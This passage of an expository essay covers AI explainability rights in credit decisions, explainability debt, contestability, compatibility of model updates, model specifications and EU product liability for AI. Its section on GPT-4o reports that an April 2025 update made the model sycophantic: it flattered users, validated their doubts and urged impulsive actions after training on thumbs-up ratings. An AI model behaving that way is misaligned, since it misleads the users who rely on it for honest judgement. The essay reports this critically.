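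The regulation comes with sample forms on which lenders can tick standard reasons. The CFPB (2023), the federal regulator of consumer finance, stated in a circular on AI and complex credit models that lenders may not rely on this checklist when the reasons on it aren't the real ones. If the network had penalised an applicant for moving house, the lender couldn't tick a box about missed payments. The CFPB's earlier *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with the same notices when decisions rely on complex algorithms.

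Neither circular is still in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that the agency withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, and PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists the 2023 circular in the same batch. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the agency reasoned that non-binding guidance creates no substantive rights and that it was reducing its own enforcement anyway. By that reasoning, the withdrawal took no rights away. The statute and Regulation B still require specific reasons, and a false reason is hard to describe as the principal one. But applicants have lost a clear official statement of these requirements, and lenders probably face somewhat less pressure to comply.

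A correct American notice could still leave out the fact that would help our applicant most. Official commentary on the regulation allows lenders to choose the principal reasons by comparing an applicant's points for each factor with the average applicant's. Compared with the averages used earlier, our applicant lost 30 points for the missed payment, 20 for income and none for debt. The notice would therefore list the missed payment and the income, but not the debt, which the applicant could pay down.

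| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 | Regulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which refusals | Automated ones, including those that draw strongly on a score | Those that use a listed high-risk system | All refusals of credit |
| Who explains | Whoever made the automated decision, which can be a credit agency | The deployer | The lender |
| What they explain | The procedure and principles actually applied | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The specific principal reasons |
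| Position in December 2026 | In force | Formally in force, but probably binds few deployers | In force, without the two circulars |

### What has to exist before anyone can answer

These rights cannot recover information that nobody kept. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm flagged families for fraud checks, and officials told parents who challenged it that they could not access its inputs. According to the expert's list in the Austrian case, a company would have needed to save the data, the rule, the value for each factor and the ranges. A company that saved only final scores could not comply even with a court order.

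Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, offer a way to check this in advance. They call a system transparent to a person in a given role to the degree that it can answer the questions that person legitimately has, which come from the person's rights and duties. An applicant with a right to contest a refusal can ask what led to it, and an auditor responsible for equal treatment can ask whether the lender judged similar applicants alike.

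They represent a decision process as a network of places that hold information and channels that transform it. Roughly, a description of the network is enough to answer a question if every more detailed description compatible with it gives the same answer. A diagram showing only that an application goes in and a decision comes out isn't enough to tell whether the applicant's address mattered, because both the formula and the network that penalises movers would fit it.

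Some questions can only be answered when two organisations combine what they know. Suppose the lender stores each applicant's data and score, while the software firm keeps the weights secret. The lender knows that our applicant was 10 points short, but not what a thousand of debt costs. The firm knows that it costs 3 points, but has never heard of the applicant. Only together can they work out that owing 3,400 less would have been enough. The same method shows what each role can find out:

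| Who asks | Question | What has to exist | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Which of my data did you use? | The stored inputs | Lender |
| Applicant | What change would have been enough? | The inputs, and the weights and cut-off from that day | Lender and firm |
| Auditor | Did similar people get the same result? | Other applicants' inputs and results | Lender |
| Court | Is the explanation true? | All of the above, with a way to rerun the decision | Lender and firm |

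Brännström and colleagues applied their framework to an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. Applying the framework before adoption is sensible because the buyer can still ask for different records or access. They also suggest that an explanation is "meaningful" under Article 86 when it settles the questions that a person legitimately needs answered in their role.

This is a useful minimum, but the CJEU asks for more. Brännström and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether the person can understand the answer, so a system could meet their standard of transparency by giving an applicant a page of algebra. The CJEU would not accept that page as an explanation. In the terms used here, their standard covers part of explainability but not what applicants expect of the system. They have good reason to deal with the records first, because a system can't give an understandable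 answer if its records don't contain one.

### Measuring what can no longer be explained

A system that could explain its decisions at release may lose this ability as its data change. Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, calls the resulting backlog *explainability debt* and proposes measuring it as

debt = sampled decisions whose best explanation falls below a set quality ÷ all sampled decisions.

The quality of an explanation is 0.5 × confidence + 0.3 × agreement + 0.2 × stability. Confidence is how much of the prediction the leading factors account for. Agreement is how similarly two explanation methods, SHAP and LIME, rank the factors. Stability is whether similar decisions keep getting similar explanations. An explanation that scores 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 on these has a quality of 0.73, which would count as debt if the required quality were 0.75.

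Pathak describes a bank fraud detector that handled 50,000 transactions a day with 98.46% accuracy. When auditors asked why it had denied one transaction, the team could not give an explanation that met the required standard. The debt that day was 23% overall and 62% for transactions above $10,000. The case illustrates why a firm should measure the debt separately for its most serious decisions, and why high accuracy is no evidence that the firm can explain them.

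The forecast in the same case is harder to accept. Pathak fitted a straight line to a year of results, with the debt rising by 0.008 a week, and reports that the line predicted the audit failure six months ahead. At that rate, the debt would rise by about 0.42 in a year, so it could end near 0.23 only if it had started below zero, and a proportion can't be negative.

The quality score also doesn't measure whether an explanation is true. Two methods can agree on the same wrong factor month after month. The lender could keep the idea of debt but measure it with the notice test instead, as the share of past refusals for which it can't produce a notice that passes. Suppose it has 2,000 refusals on file, and for 1,200 of them nobody recorded which version of the formula applied. If no other record identifies the version, the debt is at least 60%, and the lender may never be able to eliminate it.

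### From an explanation to a challenge

An applicant who understands a refusal still needs some way to challenge it. For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation and design about how explainability relates to *contestability*, the ability to challenge a decision. The experts sorted 40 cards naming ways to explain or contest a decision. They also discussed a French welfare agency's fraud detection algorithm from the perspectives of the agency and a fictional claimant the algorithm had flagged.

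The interviews led Schmude and colleagues to distinguish challenges in court from those through other channels, and challenges by individuals from those by groups. At the lender, each kind of challenge needs different information:

- An applicant whose income the lender misread needs to see the figure it used. A phone call may then be enough.
- An applicant who thinks a missed payment shouldn't cost 40 points needs the lender's justification, which no analysis of the formula will produce.
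- People refused because they moved house may need each other. One letter about a house move looks like an individual misfortune, but a consumer group with 500 such letters can show that it is a policy.

The experts also considered both principles ineffective if the policy behind a system conflicts with the values of trustworthy AI. A welfare agency that wants to discourage claims could explain every decision and hear every appeal, and claimants might still lose. These are the views of specialists, whom Schmude and colleagues recruited partly through their own networks. They did not interview anyone as a welfare claimant, and claimants might have ranked the obstacles differently.

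### Reasons that help nobody

A lender can satisfy a duty to give reasons without helping anyone. It can choose the least embarrassing of several true reasons, or send a letter too general to act on. The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that people harmed by an algorithm mostly want something done about it, and that an explanation is a poor substitute. They thought auditors who test systems from the outside might achieve more.

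CK's case supports the objection. The agency sent information that contradicted the refusal, the enforcing authority accepted it, and correcting this took years of litigation over a €10 phone contract. Empty reasons may make matters worse if they leave people feeling informed, as they did in the nutrition app experiment. Applicants who feel informed may not complain, so a lender can't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that its letters are adequate.

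Lawmakers and courts can rule out the vaguest letters explaining a decision. Under Regulation B, a lender can't justify refusing credit just by saying "you did not reach the qualifying score". The CJEU requires that people be able to understand the reasons for a decision before they contest it, so a letter that gives them nothing to contest is inadequate. These rules work less well against a lender that picks a true reason of little use, such as a missed payment that the applicant can't undo.

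Giving reasons can also change the lender's behaviour before anyone complains. A lender that has to print "because you recently moved house" on hundreds of letters has to decide whether it is willing to defend that rule. This seems to me the better reply, because it doesn't depend on each applicant having the time and knowledge to argue. But it works only if the printed reasons are the real ones. Someone has to check that, and Edwards and Veale's auditors could do it, so audits are needed alongside explanations more than in place of them.

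The lender could also test whether its letters help applicants spot mistakes. When it discovers for itself that it refused people because of misread bank statements, it can check whether those whose letters listed the income figure were more likely to have already noticed the mistake than those whose letters didn't.

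## Keeping expectations valid after release

Providers update AI systems often, usually to improve them, but users keep acting on expectations they formed with the old version. For example, a loan officer may have learned which bank statements the lender's software misreads, but the next version may misread different ones.

### A better system with worse results

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, proposed a way to measure this problem, the *compatibility score* of an update:

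compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right

Suppose the provider uses 100 examples to test two versions of a program that reads incomes from bank statements. The old version is right on 80 and the new one on 90, but the new one is right on only 70 of the 80 that the old one got right. The compatibility is 70 ÷ 80 = 0.875.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
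|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

An experienced loan officer knows the 20 kinds of statement that the old version got wrong and reads those by hand without mistakes, so all 100 incomes come out right. After the update, the officer keeps the same habits, rereading 20 statements that the program now handles correctly and accepting its ten new errors. The program's accuracy has risen from 80 to 90 percent, but the share of incomes that are right after the officer's review has fallen from 100 to 90 percent.

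If the old version gets 80 out of 100 cases right and the new version gets 90, the new version must get at least 70 of the same 80 right, so the lowest possible compatibility score is 0.875. Readers need both accuracies to see that this seemingly high score is the worst possible, so a provider that reports compatibility should report them too.

The score covers only expectations that the system will be right, but an applicant mostly wants to know whether the decision will stay the same. When the provider cut the penalty for a missed payment, some refusals became approvals. Applicants would need to know about these changes even if all of them were improvements, so the lender should also count how many decisions an update changes.

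Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary training did not produce compatible updates in three high-stakes classification tasks. This is unsurprising because ordinary training is designed to reduce errors overall, regardless of which cases people have learned to rely on. An earlier workshop version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), concluded that compatibility is essential in determining how well people and a system perform together.

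### Penalising new errors

Developers can change what training tries to minimise. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty for new errors, which in simplified form gives

total loss = loss on all cases + λ × loss on the cases that the old version got right.

With λ = 0, this is ordinary training. As λ grows, a mistake on a case that the old version got right costs more than a mistake on any other case. Suppose the provider can choose between two new versions, and each error counts as a loss of 1:

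| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Right out of 100 | 90 | 87 |
| New errors | 10 | 3 |
| Old errors that remain | 0 | 10 |
| Compatibility | 0.875 | 0.9625 |
| Total loss | 10 + 10λ | 13 + 3λ |
| Incomes right if the officer keeps old habits | 90 | 97 |

Version B has the lower loss when 13 + 3λ < 10 + 10λ, or when λ is above 3/7 (about 0.43), but it gives three fewer correct readings in every hundred. In the workshop paper's tests of a simple type of model, the first gains in compatibility generally reduced accuracy less than later ones did.

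The loss of accuracy lasts as long as the version is in use, but the benefit shrinks as people adapt. Once the officer has learned the ten new errors, version A is better because it leaves fewer statements to read by hand. The penalty makes most sense when people use a system too rarely to relearn it, or when updates arrive faster than they can adapt. If staff use the program every day, the lender might do better to choose version A and retrain them.

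Users also differ in which cases they know well. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fitted the penalty to each user to get a better trade-off between compatibility and accuracy. In one test, which treated groups such as wives and husbands as the users, the trade-off improved by about 4% to 60%. Personalizing the penalty could suit a program with a few professional users, but a lender couldn't reasonably use a different scoring formula for each applicant.

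### What happened with GPT-4o

Language models have no such list of right and wrong cases, and users may rely on a model's manner as much as on its accuracy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

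For the update, OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The update did well in standard tests, and a small group of users liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway. By Sunday 27 April it could see the problem, and it began restoring the earlier version the next day.

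A user who asks whether a business plan is good expects the answer to depend on the plan. Someone who gets praise for a bad plan has no obvious reason to suspect the model, so complaints are a poor way to detect this sort of failure. Satisfaction scores are worse, since people often enjoy praise. OpenAI also hadn't announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle.

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the protest hashtag #keep4o over nine days that month. About 13% expressed dependence on the model for work or similar purposes, 27% expressed attachment to it, and some expressed both. One user who ran a creative business wrote that losing it "without prior notice is a huge blow to business". Others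 objected mainly to losing the choice. OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days.

The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest hashtag, so they can't show how most users felt. They do show two kinds of expectation a benchmark would miss. People had built working routines around how GPT-4o behaved, and some had come to expect its company. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that research on AI companions supports reading the protest as grief, not as a considered judgement that the newer models were less capable. That may fit many of the posts about friendship, but someone whose prompts no longer work has a practical complaint, even if the new model is better for most people.

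According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), the head of ChatGPT confirmed in late September 2025 that the service could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. There may be good safety reasons for this, but it made the model name on the screen, which had been the user's best clue to what to expect, unreliable in the conversations where people were most vulnerable. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about successive releases, includes a similar complaint from a user who felt that ChatGPT ignored their choice of model. It also includes one from a subscriber who kept asking GPT-4o whether it could use the camera yet, after seeing that feature demonstrated. Providers can therefore break users' expectations by advertising a change too early, as well as by making one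 without telling users clearly.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Its reasons were that newer models now had more of the warmth and creative ability that users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share could still be hundreds of thousands of people, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users the previous spring, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. One of the newer models OpenAI named was GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March, 26 days after GPT-4o, so anyone who had moved to it on OpenAI's advice had to switch again.

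### Fixed versions, notices and retirement periods

Providers can let customers stay on a fixed version of a model. Firms that build on OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) have been able to choose either a dated model or a name such as "chatgpt-4o-latest", which followed the version used in ChatGPT. A lender that wants stable expectations should use a dated model and test each successor on past loan applications before switching.

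But a fixed version also keeps its faults. A firm that had stayed on the April 2025 version of GPT-4o would have kept giving users flattering answers after OpenAI had withdrawn it. A model that never changes can also become less accurate when the conditions around it change, as the lender's network did when a new employer brought in hundreds of movers.

A change notice can correct expectations if it describes the behaviour that changed. Our loan officer needs to read "now handles blurry scans, but misreads joint accounts", not "improved accuracy". After April 2025, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. But according to the workshop paper on compatibility, the differences between two models often cannot be summarised in a form people can understand. The paper recommends that a system also report its confidence in each prediction, which would at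 least direct the officer to the doubtful cases.

*Retirement periods* give people time to relearn. ChatGPT users got 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's final removal, after an earlier warning in August. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* offers large organisations and universities access to some older models for a limited transition period. An individual who uses ChatGPT to run a small business may need that time just as much. OpenAI kept GPT-4o in the API when it retired the model from ChatGPT, so customers with technical staff could use it for longer.

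Our lender can ask for more than a consumer can. Its contract with the software firm could fix the version, require a list of decisions that an update would change, and set a notice period long enough to repeat the prediction test. If applicants' accuracy on the test fell below the required 80%, the lender would explain the change before using the update.

### Published statements of intended behaviour

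Version notes describe what has changed. Some developers also publish what they want every version to do. OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out rules and defaults, and which of them the firms and people using a model may change. Anthropic published a much longer version of its *constitution* in January 2026. In it, Anthropic sets a few absolute prohibitions, but mostly explains values and asks the model to use judgement. Anthropic acknowledges that clear rules make behaviour more predictable and violations easier to identify, but favours judgement because rules can fail in situations that nobody foresaw.

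These documents are weak evidence of what a model will do. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the sycophantic update. OpenAI uses the document in training and its testers keep it in mind, but the company admitted afterwards that stating goals "isn't enough on its own" without strong tests of whether models meet them. The Model Spec also doesn't tell users exactly how a particular product will behave. A bank's chatbot may behave differently from ChatGPT because the bank has changed some defaults, and customers usually can't see the bank's instructions.

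Outside researchers have tried to measure the gap between developers' published specifications and their models' behavior. *SpecEval* (2025), by Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from those specifications. Language models wrote the test prompts, and the developers' own models judged the answers. The study found gaps in compliance of up to 20 percent. This doesn't mean that a fifth of everyday answers break the rules, because the judging models can make mistakes and prompts designed to test a rule are harder than most ordinary conversations. The criticism is still fair, since developers' models fell short of the developers' own standards even when the developers' own models were judging.

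A specification is more useful for normative expectations, which people keep even when a system disappoints them. Before OpenAI's rollback in April 2025, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "clearly has different goals than they want for it", and pointed to the section on sycophancy in OpenAI's specification. Without that section, OpenAI could have treated the complaints as a matter of taste. OpenAI then criticised itself by the same standard.

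It is unclear whether anyone can enforce a document like OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI describes it as a window into what the company is aiming for, which is weaker than a promise. EU consumer law makes a similar distinction for codes of conduct. A trader that says it is bound by a code may mislead consumers by breaking it, but only if the commitment is firm and verifiable rather than aspirational. "The model should not flatter users" would probably fail that test. A promise to announce every update has a better chance, because it concerns the company's own conduct and anyone can check it. Companies can also rewrite their specifications, so critics need dated copies to tell whether a company changed its model to fit the specification or changed the specification to fit the model.

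### The safety a person is entitled to expect

Under the European Union's product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The company doesn't set this standard. Someone harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. Software now counts as a product, even when people use it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

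The preamble, in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), explains that courts should ask what safety the public at large is entitled to expect, not what any particular person expects. This makes the legal standard very different from transparency:

| | Transparency | Defectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Whose expectation | The people who deal with the system | The public at large |
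| What it concerns | Any stated behaviour | Safety |
| What kind of expectation | What the system will do | What people are entitled to |
| How to establish it | Test people's predictions | A court considers the product, its presentation, its foreseeable uses and its intended users |

If everyone knows that a self-driving car will crash in fog, the car is transparent in that respect, but a court could still find it defective. A driver who believes the car can never crash has no legal claim merely because that expectation proves wrong.

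A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from a software update within its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can send updates. Under the preamble, a manufacturer also remains liable for harm if it designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour. But releasing a better version doesn't by itself make the old one defective.

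The directive covers only death and injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health; damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work; and the loss of data that isn't used for work. It doesn't cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss, so our refused applicant gets nothing from it, however defective the scoring formula. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents that act for bank customers, noting that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear their agents' losses. Separate rules on AI liability might fill some of these gaps, but *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers are divided over bringing them back.

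### Proving a defect that nobody can see

Suppose a self-driving car leaves a foggy road and injures its owner. The owner has to prove that the car was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. If a neural network drives the car, the owner has no way to find out what went wrong inside the network.

The directive helps in two steps. First, once the owner presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The manufacturer may have to compile new documents from what it holds, and the court can require it to present them in an easily understood form. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets.

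Second, the court presumes some of what the owner would otherwise have to prove:

| If | the court presumes |
|---|---|
| the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence | a defect |
| the car breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | a defect |
| an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | a defect |
| the car is defective and such defects typically cause this kind of harm | that the defect caused the harm |
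| proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | the defect, the causal link or both |

The last row is meant for opaque systems. The preamble mentions machine learning, and cases where a claimant would have to explain "the inner workings of an AI system". The owner doesn't have to explain why the network makes proof difficult. They only have to argue that it does, and show that a defect probably exists or probably caused the crash.

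The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions, which gives it a reason to build an explainable system. A firm will win if its logs show that the car was working and the owner turned the wheel. A firm that has only a network it can't interpret may have no evidence to rebut the presumption. Missing logs can also count directly against the firm, because failing to record what the law requires is a breach of the second kind in the table. But the EU has postponed the AI Act's logging duties, along with Article 13, for many AI systems, so this argument will often be unavailable until those duties apply.

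Another defence may help manufacturers of opaque systems. A manufacturer isn't liable if scientific and technical knowledge, at any time while the product was under its control, wasn't advanced enough to discover the defect. A firm could argue that nobody could have found the fault in a network of billions of numbers. The defence should fail if testing the car in fog would have revealed the danger, because a firm can discover that a car crashes without knowing why. Countries may exclude the defence in some circumstances, and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland plans to do so. It also reports that the Finnish and Swedish drafts had dropped the word "excessive" from the test for the last presumption, which would make it easier for claimants to use.

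### When the new rules start

The directive applies to products that firms place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products. However, a substantial modification to software, through an update or the system's own continued learning, counts as making a new product available on the day it happens. A major update in 2027 may therefore bring an older AI system under the new rules.

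Because this is a directive, each country has to pass its own law to implement it by 9 December 2026. In June, Faegre Drinker counted 13 countries with no significant public progress, including France, Spain and Poland. LexBlog's *EU member states begin rolling out new product liability rules* (2025), since updated, lists Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having adopted their laws by August 2026. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the governing coalition's press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). In countries that miss the deadline, injured people may at first have to rely on the old national rules.

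### Lowering expectations with warnings

If liability depends on what people may expect, a firm can avoid it by telling them to expect very little. Many chatbots already carry a notice that they make mistakes, and a manufacturer could hand over a car with a list of a thousand ways it might crash.

Under the directive, courts consider how a firm presents its product, so warnings matter to some extent. But the preamble states that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and that firms can't avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". A manufacturer also can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person. Even if a clear warning about fog changes how the owner predicts the car will behave, the owner is still entitled to the same level of safety if the manufacturer could reasonably have made the car slow down or refuse to drive.

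Warnings can still help a firm indirectly. A court may reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, which could include ignoring a clear warning. A firm can also define its product's purpose narrowly, for instance by stating that a chatbot isn't for medical or emotional advice. But courts have to consider foreseeable use, including reasonable misuse, so this works only if people mostly comply. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice". After that, it would be hard for OpenAI to call such use unforeseeable.

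A slower change in what judges consider reasonable safety is harder to guard against. If every chatbot invents facts and every car struggles in fog, judges may come to think the public isn't entitled to anything better. The word "entitled" should prevent some of this, since people can still demand safety that they no longer predict. But judges need a benchmark for reasonable safety, and the products already on sale are an easy one to use. Mandatory safety rules are the best protection, because a product that lacks the safety required by law is defective regardless of what the public is used to.
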